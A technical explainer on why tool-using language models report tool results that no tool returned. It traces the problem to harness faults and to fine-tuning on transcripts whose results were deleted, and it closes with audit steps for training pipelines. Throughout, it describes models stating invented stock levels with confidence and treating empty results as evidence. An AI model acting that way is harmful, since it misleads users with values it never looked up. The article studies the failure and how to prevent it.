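# Invented tool results: how training on results a model never saw causes them, and how to prevent it

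## Tool calls, training transcripts and the loss

A language model is a program that reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits, punctuation) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It produces text by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. A tool-using model can also write requests to outside programs such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. Developers connect models to tools because models can't learn the answers to many questions in training, such as how many units of a product are on a warehouse shelf this morning.

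A fabricated tool result is a value that a model reports as if a tool had returned it, when no tool did. The model's training data is one of several possible causes. The mechanism depends on what happens when a tool-using model runs and what happens to the record of that run when it becomes training data.

### How a tool call works

The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The developer first sends the user's message with a list of tools, each with a name and a schema for its arguments. The model either answers directly or writes a structured request, containing a tool name and arguments, and stops. The developer's software, called the harness, reads the request, runs the database query or web request, adds the output to the conversation as a tool result, and sends the whole conversation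 back. The model continues with another call or an answer, and the loop ends when it stops for any reason other than a tool call. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers do the harness's work in the same order. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes an equivalent five-step flow, in which the tool definitions, the original prompt, the call and the tool's output all go back to the model before it writes its reply.

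So the model can get this morning's stock level only from the context, which is the sequence of tokens that the harness sends.

An invented result doesn't prove that the training data was bad, because a harness that fails to stop the model after a tool call can produce one on its own. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The harness set no stop sequence (a string at which generation halts) and gave priority to any line that began with "Final Answer". If a model wrote a call and a final answer together, the episode ended before the call ran, and the user got an answer containing a result that no tool had produced. In one experimental condition, the harness executed no tool call in 469 of the proprietary models' runs, and in 462 of those the model had written the call and answer together.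 One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface.

### From transcript to training example

A transcript is the full record of one task: instructions, user messages, the model's text, tool calls and tool results. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to reproduce the model-written parts of many transcripts, token by token. Converting a transcript into the loss, a number that training can reduce, takes three steps.

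First, a chat template turns the list of messages into one string, with special markers to show where each message starts and who produced it. Each model family has its own template, and the transcripts used for training often come from a different model. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises re-rendering every turn in the template of the model being trained, because otherwise that model learns a format it will never encounter in use.

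Next, a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, and the sequences get long. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 30,395 tool transcripts, which averaged 6.3 tool calls and about 13,000 tokens each, including the system prompt and tool definitions.

Then comes the loss. At each position the model reads the recorded tokens up to that point and assigns a probability to the token that the record has next. It does not write anything of its own while this happens, so an early mistake cannot carry over into later positions. The loss is a penalty for giving the recorded token a low probability, and training adjusts the model to shrink it:

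$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. $N$ is the number of tokens in the transcript, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ is the context, all the tokens before position $i$. $p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded token in that context. The loss mask $m_i$ is 1 if the token is a target and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the targets, so $L$ is an average per target. With natural logarithms, a target with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the numerator, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

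Published formulas differ slightly. Yuan and colleagues sum over the assistant's tokens without dividing. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) weight tool-result tokens, which they call observations, by $\lambda$, so that $m_i$ is 1 for the model's own tokens, $\lambda$ for results and 0 for the task prompt. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 masks all results, and setting it to 1 gives result tokens the same weight as the model's own. This choice affects a lot of text, since about 45% of the tokens in the command-line transcripts they used were results.

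The mask appears in the formula only as a multiplier in front of the logarithm and in the count underneath, not inside $y_{<i}$. A tool result with $m_i = 0$ therefore adds nothing to the loss at its own positions, but it remains part of the context for every token that follows. It still affects what the model learns, because the loss on the answer depends on how well the model used the result. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, removes the interpreter's output from the loss so that the model does not memorise it, but keeps it as context. Language-model software also has an attention mask, a separate setting that stops the model from reading certain tokens, so "masked tool results" could refer to either kind of mask.

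In Verma's handbook, the mask is usually 1 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 for tool results, retrieved pages, user messages and system instructions. Training libraries often set the mask using markers in the chat template that enclose the assistant's text. The template for Qwen3.5, a recent model family, lacks these markers. According to Verma, a widely used library then either raises an error or returns a mask of all zeros, which leaves training with no targets. Verma recommends adding the markers to the template. To catch this and similar faults before training, Verma also recommends checking that the mask is as long as the token sequence, is not all zeros and is 0 for every tool result, and reading one decoded example.

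### One stock lookup, three training examples

In a short example transcript, a user asks how many units of item K-417 are in stock. The model calls the tool `get_stock` with K-417 as its argument. The tool returns a quantity of 37, and the model answers that there are 37 units. A developer could end up training on any of three versions of this transcript.

| Part of the transcript | Version one: complete, result masked | Version two: complete, result trained on | Version three: result deleted, answer kept |
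|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | context only | context only | context only |
| Call to `get_stock` | target | target | target |
| Result: 37 | context only | target | absent |
| Answer: "37 units" | target | target | target |

In version one, the model has the tool result in its context, a few tokens before the answer. It can give "37" a high probability by copying it from the result, and training strengthens the habit a developer wants: calling the tool, reading the result and reporting it.

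The only change in version two is that $m_i$ is now 1 at the result's tokens. The answer still has the same context and evidence, but the model is also trained to predict the result from the question and the call alone. Nothing in the question or the call fixes the quantity at 37, so the "37" in the result is an unsupported target, meaning that neither the context nor the model's own knowledge supplies its content. In deployment, however, a working harness inserts the real output at that position, so the model never has to write it. Whether training on results does harm is disputed. Verma warns that it teaches a model to invent page contents and field values, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately train on results.

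Version three removes the result from $y_{<i}$ and leaves the answer and its mask unchanged. The words "37 units" now follow a call with no result. They are still a target, so training still raises the probability of "37" in that context, where the model can only produce it by guessing. The unsupported target has also moved into the answer, which the model actually writes for users.

Versions two and three have separate faults, which are easy to confuse because both involve a tool result and a training setting. Version two has a tool result as a target, while version three has an answer as a target with its evidence missing from the context. Changing $m_i$ from 1 to 0 turns version two back into version one, but no mask setting for the result can fix version three, because there is no result to mask. A developer who hears that a pipeline masks all tool results might conclude that the model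 never saw them and worry about version one, which is sound. Missing the fault in version three is a worse error, and the mask won't reveal it. Version three passes all of Verma's mask checks: the lengths match, the sum is above zero, and no result has a mask of 1, since no result is there.

A deletion can also remove only part of a result. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, deliberately made partial versions of this fault to get labelled examples of unsupported answers for testing detectors. In one of their methods, a language model takes a tool transcript with a correct answer and deletes fields that the answer relies on from the tool result. In one example, a colour-conversion tool returned red 184, green 147 and blue 115. After red and blue are deleted, the result holds only the green value, but the answer still gives all three. Ten people reviewed a sample of the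 dataset and agreed with the label in 93% of the cases marked as unsupported additions. If these edited transcripts were used as fine-tuning targets, they would be examples of version three.

### Which errors count as a fabricated tool result

Researchers use "tool hallucination" for several different errors, and the rate of one is a poor guide to the others. They are easiest to distinguish by where in the loop they occur.

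Some tool hallucinations occur in the call itself, before there is any result. The model may name a tool that does not exist, such as `check_warehouse` when the list contains only `get_stock`, or add an argument that the tool does not accept. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies these errors, along with arguments of the wrong type and calls to a real tool that was unavailable at that step. A harness can catch all of them by checking the call against its list of tools, without knowing the right answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also counts the choice of a real but unsuitable tool as a hallucination.

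A wrong argument value is harder to catch. Suppose the model calls the tool with K-471 when it should have used another product's code, and the tool returns 12 units. The call is valid and the answer "12 units" matches the result, but it is about the wrong product. Gurram tested the effect of such errors by replacing one argument in the first call of a run with a wrong but valid value. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the replacement, the replacement raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%.

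Another kind of error is a misreading, in which the model receives a result but reports it wrongly. For example, the tool returns 37 and the model writes 73, or the tool returns an empty reply and the model takes it to mean that the shelf is empty. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case that combines a wrong argument with a misreading. A factory's analytics agent, asked about defects at a bonding station, made up a plausible identifier for the station. The query matched no rows, and the agent took the empty result to mean that there had been no failures and reported excellent quality. The agent had invented an input to the tool, but the empty result was real. In a controlled experiment on the same problem, 43% of the identifier values across 72 tool calls were invented.

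Strictly, a fabricated tool result is a value or event that the model attributes to a tool that did not return it. It can occur with no call at all, as in Gurram's runs, after a call that returned nothing usable, or as an extra detail added to a good result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this last kind separately from related failures. It used 750 tasks that required a tool, and the simulated tools returned values chosen to contradict what a model would probably remember. Across 19 models, 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks had no valid call, 0.7% to 30.4% had a call whose result the model disregarded, and 0.1% to 2.4% had invented additions. The low rate of invented additions is only weak reassurance, because every completed call in this benchmark returned a usable value and the models had little occasion to make one up.

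In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a well-formed call, for example for the stock quantity of a given product code, and returned a reply that was empty, corrupted, redacted or otherwise useless. The model's context then resembled the one in version three, with a question and a call but no quantity. When a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on what the tool returned, it gave a value without any warning in 13.95% of 688 trials. That figure covers somewhat more than the strict definition, because it includes answers that repeat a corrupted string, which the tool did return, and answers that misread missing data as zero.

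## Why an unseen result teaches a model to guess

In the third version of the stock transcript, training raises the probability of "37 units" after a call with no result. One such example has little effect, but a data pipeline that loses results is likely to lose many of them, and the missing quantities will differ between transcripts. The loss formula determines what the model learns from these transcripts.

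### The lowest loss is an average over the missing results

Let $c$ be the context that the model can read, $o$ the tool result missing from it, and $y$ the answer in the transcript. Whoever wrote the answer, a person or another model, had read $o$, so the answers follow the distribution $p(y \mid c, o)$. The model in training reads only $c$. It has to settle on one set of probabilities, $q(y \mid c)$, for every result that could have stood in the gap. Its average loss in that context is

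$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\,\log q(y \mid c) \;=\; H\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\big) + D\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big), \qquad p(y \mid c) = \sum_o p(o \mid c)\,p(y \mid c, o)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in that context. Changing the model cannot reduce it. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces $p(y \mid c)$, the mix of answers in the data, with each missing result weighted by how often it occurred.

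Suppose that many transcripts contain the same question about item K-417 and the same call. The tool returned 37 in 50% of them, 12 in 30% and 0 in 20%, and the pipeline deleted the result every time. If each quantity is a single token, the best the model can do is to give the three values probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its loss on the quantity is then

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{1}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{1}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{1}{0.2} \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

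A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. With the result in the context, the loss on the same token could fall to zero. The table compares other ways a model could spread its probability.

| What the model does without the result | 37 | 12 | 0 | "I have no result" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Treats the three values as equally likely | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 1.10 |
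| Matches the data, but admits ignorance one time in ten | 45% | 27% | 18% | 10% | 1.14 |
| Commits almost fully to the commonest value | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2.31 |
| Admits ignorance nine times in ten | 5% | 3% | 2% | 90% | 3.33 |

The most honest model in the table has the highest loss because no target in this data includes a statement that the result is missing. Any probability the model gives to such a statement leaves less for the recorded answers, so the loss is lowest when that probability is zero.

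The model learns an average of the probabilities of each answer, so it doesn't learn to answer with the mean stock level, which is about 22 units in the example and appears in no transcript. Suppose real stock levels keep to the same proportions as in the example. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model answers 37 every time and is wrong half the time. If the software samples from the probabilities, the answers vary between 37, 12 and 0, and match the real level only 38% of the time. In both cases the user reads a plain statement such as "There are 37 units", because the model learns the original writers' wording along with the values, and those writers had seen the number and had no reason to hedge.

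The derivation applies when the same context recurs often, but most real contexts are unique because they contain dates, names and order numbers. A model can then also lower its training loss by memorising which number belongs to which transcript. The derivation also covers only contexts that lack the result. A model trained on a mixture of complete and incomplete transcripts can learn to copy a result when there is one and guess when there isn't. Such a model would look sound while the tools worked, but it would guess when a tool failed or when the harness let it keep writing after a call without waiting for the result.

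### Earlier statements of the argument

The same reasoning appeared in work on imitation before tool-using language models were common. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce recorded demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning is one form of it. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) considers a human demonstrator who has information the model lacks. The human seldom needs to ask questions, so the model learns to ask few and has to fill in what the human knew. Gao notes that sampling from the averaged distribution is mathematically the same as first drawing a value for the hidden information and then acting as if one had observed it. In the stock lookup, a model that samples "12 units" behaves just like one that first drew a result of 12 and then reported it accurately, so the output looks like a specific tool result and not like a vague or blended answer.

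Gao worried most that the failure is silent, because nothing in the model's behaviour shows that a developer forgot to supply some piece of information. Gao also points out that the demonstrator and the model can differ in ability even when they read the same problem. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic uses a calculator less often than a weaker model should.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen after a model guesses. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When asked to choose, the model correctly gives each box a probability of one half. But in every record the opened box held the prize, so once the model has picked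 a box at random, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, even though the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own choice as evidence of something only the expert knew.

A stock agent can go wrong in the same way. After writing "37 units", it may say that no reorder is needed this week, because every quantity stated in its training transcripts came from a real lookup. A second example shows how such an error can persist. An expert repeatedly picks among five slot-machine arms, choosing the best arm 60% of the time. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. In one run, a model that treated its own past picks as if the expert had made them chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, though it collected only five rewards. When the model instead treated its picks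 as carrying no information about the best arm, it moved towards that arm in all three runs shown. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the mathematics behind them is general.

According to Ortega and colleagues, neither a more expressive model nor more data removes this bias. Their remedy needs the expert to say, during training, what it would have done in the situations that the model's own actions led to. They describe learning the right behaviour from fixed records alone as an open problem, because the hidden variable is unknown. Deleted tool results are an easier case because the hidden variable was recorded in a log, and a developer who still has the log can restore it.

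John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual knowledge in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he described the facts a model learns in initial training as a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning to read answers off it. A fine-tuning example with a question about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to answer correctly if the graph already contains the answer. But if the question is about the name of the film about Han Solo and the title isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer without having the information. The person who writes the example usually can't tell whether the model has the answer. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on the output of a larger one with more knowledge.

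Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's talk and limited its argument to requests that the model must answer from its own knowledge. Other requests come with a text that should support the whole answer, such as a document to summarise. A tool transcript is normally a request of this second kind, because the tool's result supports the answer. Deleting the result turns the example into a knowledge question that the model can't answer, however much it knows.

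One reader objected under Goldberg's essay that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters would simply add the missing fact, so the model would learn "Solo" rather than a habit of bluffing. That is a fair point about film titles, but a model that has memorised a stock level of 37 for K-417 will be wrong as soon as someone buys a unit. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination compared with the base model. This is evidence against the claim that all supervised fine-tuning teaches models to make things up, but it doesn't show what the unsupported part of the data does. To find that out, an experimenter has to vary how much of the data is unsupported.

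### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model on facts it didn't know, using factual questions and no tools. To find out what their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers per question. If none was correct, they labelled the fact unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each, and tested it on questions about other facts.

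The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best score on held-out development questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy was lower than for a model fine-tuned on the same set without the unknown facts. The gap grew with their share. A linear fit summarised the pattern:

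$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two counts are of the known and unknown examples the model had learned so far. The fit explained 86% of the variance.

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. When the training set consisted only of unknown facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had answered correctly with all ten sets of examples, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. It also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. For example, learning where unknown places are located made the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned a general behaviour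 of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

Later work partly explains how this spreads. As *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a model gets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses that its fine-tuning data paired with unfamiliar questions. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of that fact, even in unrelated contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations* itself separates the types of knowledge and the tasks that earlier experiments had mixed together.

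Kang's finding bears most directly on tools. If it holds for tool transcripts, a model that receives an empty or failed reply will imitate whatever followed calls without a usable result in its training data, which in a version-three dataset is a confident number.

Other parts of these experiments apply less well to tool use. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short questions, and they counted wrong answers rather than values attributed to a tool. Their unknown facts were also fixed, so the model could memorise them one by one, and early stopping worked because this memorising was slow. A model can learn that a plausible two-digit number follows a call to `get_stock` without memorising anything. It could pick up that pattern early in training, and early stopping would then protect a tool-using model less than it protected PaLM 2-S. This is an inference from the derivation, and the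 closed-book experiments can't test it.

### Dialogue replies that go beyond their source

An older comparison is closer to tool use in one respect, because the model is given a text that should support its reply. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined datasets in which people chatted about a topic with a passage of background text to draw on. Two linguists checked 200 replies from each of three datasets against the passages, then did the same for replies from models fine-tuned on that data. The table gives the share of replies with at least some content that the passage did not support.

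| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, and DoHA, which was built to read the passage and the conversation separately, both went beyond the source more often than the people they had learned from. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards supported statements, stayed close to the human rate on two datasets and fell well below it on Wizard of Wikipedia. However, 42.0% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were supported but uncooperative, meaning that they ignored the conversation, often because CTRL copied large parts of the passage. The figure for humans was 8.5%.

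The derivation predicts that a model will match the unsupported share of its data. Dziri and colleagues offer several hypotheses for why models exceed it, including errors that build on earlier errors, habits from pretraining, and how the software picked tokens, but they tested none of them. They used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 60% and drops the rest. Applied to K-417 in the stock example, this rule keeps 37 and 12, drops 0, and raises the probability of 37 from 50% to 62.5%. A rule like this could make unsupported replies more common where they are already the majority, but whether it did so in these datasets is unknown.

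The dialogue study is suggestive evidence at best about invented tool results. About half or more of the unsupported human replies consisted mainly of opinions and personal experience, which are normal in a chat and have little in common with a made-up stock level. The study also had no comparison model fine-tuned on a cleaned version of the same data, so it can't show how much of the behaviour came from the unsupported replies. Its firmest finding is that most replies in the three datasets, which researchers had trained on for years, went beyond what the source text could support.

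### The rival account: pretraining statistics and scoring

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination without assuming any fault in the fine-tuning data. One part of their argument covers pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and the other covers what developers do afterwards.

The pretraining part shows that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Take any language model and use it as a classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and an error otherwise. Test this classifier on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. If it often gets the label wrong, the model must also often generate errors:

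$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate (the letters stand for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. Their ratio is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. Ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because any simple rescaling of the probabilities that reduced the mismatch would also reduce the loss.

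Birthdays of little-known people follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked the error rate on such facts to the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the data is true. This statistical reason for error does not apply to facts that recur or follow a rule.

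The second part concerns how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues list score this way. Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission. For example, answering "37" for K-417 without looking earns half a point on average, while saying that the lookup returned nothing earns zero. Developers who select and tune models for these scores therefore reward guessing.

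Neither this account nor the missing-result account needs a false statement in the training data. In version three, "37 units" was true when someone wrote it. Both accounts also rely on the loss making the model's probabilities match the data. This is compatible with Gao's claim that imitation leaves a model miscalibrated, because that claim concerns the confidence the model's sentences express. The model can correctly give "37" a probability of 0.5 and still write a sentence that expresses no doubt.

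Kalai and colleagues give an example of missing context. A trigram model, a design common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", its input is "out of" both times, so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model whose window is too short. In version three, the window is long enough but the deciding words have been removed from the dataset, so the same arithmetic applies.

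The accounts differ on what causes invented results and how to prevent them. On Kalai and colleagues' view, a model can invent a tool result even if every transcript it trained on was complete, because it already tended to guess and no score penalized guessing. So a developer can't tell the cause from an invented result alone. To distinguish the two causes, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a base model on complete transcripts and another on cut ones, keep the scoring the same, and compare what each writes after a failed call. The pretraining theorem also doesn't fully fit stock levels, because it assumes that each question has one fixed answer that more data could reveal, and today's quantity can't be learned from old transcripts, however many there are.

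*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models how a frequent pairing in the pretraining text can lead a model towards the wrong answer even though the prompt favours a rarer one. A tool-using model that failed this way would override a result it had been given, which is a different failure from inventing a missing one.

Together, the accounts suggest that cut transcripts strengthen a tendency the base model already has. A developer can use fine-tuning to teach the model what to write when a lookup returns nothing, and version three teaches it to state a number.

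### When the missing context never changes

Plenty of things go missing from training transcripts without forcing a model to guess. Suppose a company's instructions always tell the model to give stock in whole units, and the pipeline drops that line from every transcript. The sum over missing contexts then has a single term, so $p(y \mid c)$ equals $p(y \mid c, o)$ and there is nothing to average. The model learns to give whole units without being told to, which is a habit and not a guess. In general, the loss that a deletion adds at its lowest point is

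$$I(y; o \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid c, o)$$

This is the information that the missing text carried about the answer, beyond what the rest of the context provides. It is 1.03 nats for K-417 and zero for the dropped instruction. It is also zero if the missing text varies but the answer doesn't depend on it, as with a warehouse's postal address in a reply about quantities. The same is true if the rest of the context reveals the missing text, as when a later tool result repeats the quantity.

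Ortega and colleagues similarly conclude that self-delusions don't arise if no hidden variable affects the expert's actions, and that they matter little if the model's observations are informative enough to identify it. They support this mathematically and report no test on language-model transcripts with fixed and varying parts removed.

A result counts as fixed only if it stays the same wherever the model will run, not just within the dataset. If all the transcripts come from one week in which the warehouse held 37 units of K-417, deleting the result doesn't raise the loss, because the model memorises 37. It then repeats that number the following month, when the stock may have changed. A low training loss doesn't rule out this error, because the loss is computed on data from the same week.

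Removing instructions can cause a similar problem when a dataset combines several shops, even if each shop's own instructions never change. Suppose half the transcripts come from a shop that accepts returns for 30 days and half from one that accepts them for 14. If the pipeline has removed both sets of instructions and nothing else in the context identifies the shop, the lowest reachable loss on the number of days is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. The model will then state either policy with equal probability, without expressing any doubt.

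## Finding results the model will not see

To find these gaps, a developer has to compare what the writer of each answer could read with what the model will read at the same point in training. Several programs process the text in between, and most of them can shorten it without raising an error, because a transcript that lacks a result is still valid text.

### How results go missing

In the simplest case, a developer exports conversations from a log, and the export keeps the user's and assistant's messages but drops the tool's. Published datasets have related gaps. Ivanov and colleagues built their detector dataset from ToolACE, a public collection of 11,300 tool dialogues, and found that many dialogues with one call ended right after it, with no result or answer. These gaps do no harm as they stand, because no answer follows them. Ivanov and colleagues had a language model write both the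 missing results and the answers. If they had generated only the answers, each of these dialogues would have had an unsupported target.

Missing results can affect calls as well as answers. In *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs*, Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta (2026) removed earlier requests and responses from the prompts in one of two training sets. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set to write the next call. The model with the stripped prompts got 39.2% of held-out calls exactly right, against 56.9% for the other. The gap in choosing the right tool name was only 7.7 points, so many of the extra errors were probably in the arguments, which often come from earlier results. This pilot used one random seed and did not measure invented results, but it is a reason to audit the arguments of calls too.

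Length limits are another cause. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the fine-tuning tool in version 1.12 of TRL, an open-source training library, cuts each example to its first 1,024 tokens by default. The transcripts that Yuan and colleagues used averaged about 13,000 tokens, so this default would keep about 8% of a typical one and usually remove both the results and the answer. That wastes data but does not leave an answer without its evidence. Packing, which fits several examples into blocks of fixed length, can separate an answer from its evidence. One of TRL's packing modes splits long examples and another cuts wherever a block ends, so a block can begin with "37 units" when the result is at the end of the previous block. TRL's default packing mode discards the overflow instead.

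Some software shortens a transcript from the beginning instead. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.agent_chat* describes a data loader with an option to drop the oldest exchanges until the conversation fits, while always keeping the last one. It cuts only at user messages, so it never separates a call from its result. But suppose a user asks for the stock of K-417 and two questions later asks how many units would remain after an order of ten. The answer, 27, depends on a result in the first exchange, which the loader may have dropped. Raschka's explainer on prompt templates similarly warns that removing an old message but keeping the reply that depended on it leaves a sequence that is syntactically valid but no longer makes sense.

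Chat templates delete text too. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that Qwen3's template keeps the model's reasoning after the last message from a real user and strips all earlier reasoning. Tool results stay, but a later answer may quote a figure that the model worked out only in the deleted reasoning. Many deployed models lose their earlier reasoning in the same way. Models differ, according to Fireworks AI, which offers model training and hosting. Qwen 3.5 always strips reasoning from before the latest user message, and Kimi K2.7 Code always keeps it. DeepSeek V4 keeps it if the training example declares a list of tools and strips it otherwise, so an export that loses the tool list would also lose the reasoning.

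Long-running agents often replace old turns with a summary. If the original model could see only the summary of those turns when it answered, the summary is also the right context for training. The problem arises when a pipeline summarises the turns after the model has answered, or stores only the final, shortened history and trains on answers from before the cut. *ContextPilot* (2026), which trains agents to manage their own context, divides each transcript into snapshots at every edit to the context, so each answer can keep the context that existed when the model wrote it. This turned 3,068 transcripts into 51,469 training examples.

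Few published cases involve cancelled calls. An agent may send three calls at once, for products K-417, K-418 and K-419, and a timeout may cancel the second. If the log has no entry for the cancelled call's result, it holds three calls and two results, 37 and 12. For data formats without call identifiers, NVIDIA's loader pairs calls with results in order, so it would attach K-419's result, 12, to K-418 and leave K-419 with none.

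There are also few published cases of annotators looking something up without recording it. An annotator might open a stock page in a browser, write "37 units" and never save the page. That page is the hidden information in Gao's argument about demonstrators. Comparing the training example with the original log won't reveal the lookup, because the log never contained the result either.

### Checking what the trainer receives

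The usual quality filters do not check for these gaps. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, filters its transcripts for tool errors, valid structure, correct answers and overall quality. *SearchArt* (2026) keeps only transcripts with a correct final answer and discards those in which more than 20% of the tool calls failed. The pipeline renders and shortens transcripts after this filtering, which can remove the evidence for a correct answer. The audit therefore has to examine the trainer's actual input. Its steps have to be done in order because each depends on the one before.

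**An auditor should render each whole conversation through the real chat template**, with the tool list and settings that the training run will use. Rendering only part of a conversation can produce different text, as an example in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* shows. A user asks for 2 × 3 and Qwen3 calls a multiplication tool. Rendered at that point, the model's turn starts with an empty reasoning block, followed by the call. Once the tool's result, 6, is added, the template renders the same turn without the block. Nothing of value is lost here because the block was empty, but an auditor who rendered the conversation turn by turn would have read text that the trainer never receives.

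TRL has a function that checks whether a template leaves earlier messages unchanged, and another that supplies a corrected template. For some model families, TRL swaps in its own template when the developer chooses to train only on the assistant's messages, so an auditor who renders with the model's original template may be reading the wrong text.

One conversation can also become several training examples. If a template removes reasoning from earlier turns, Fireworks AI's training recipe splits the conversation at user messages so that each answer appears with the reasoning from its own turn. The recipe can write the rendered examples to a file that marks which tokens are targets. The auditor should check every example in that file, since an answer's evidence may be present in one example and missing from another.

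Truncation and packing can happen after rendering, so the rendered text may be longer than what the model reads. The auditor should save the token IDs from a real training batch and decode them into text. Tokenizing the rendered text again is not a safe substitute, because decoding a sequence and re-encoding the text can produce different tokens, as Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* points out. *Agentic RL* makes this point about reinforcement learning, but tokenizers behave the same way in fine-tuning. The auditor should check the longest transcripts most closely, because length limits affect them first.

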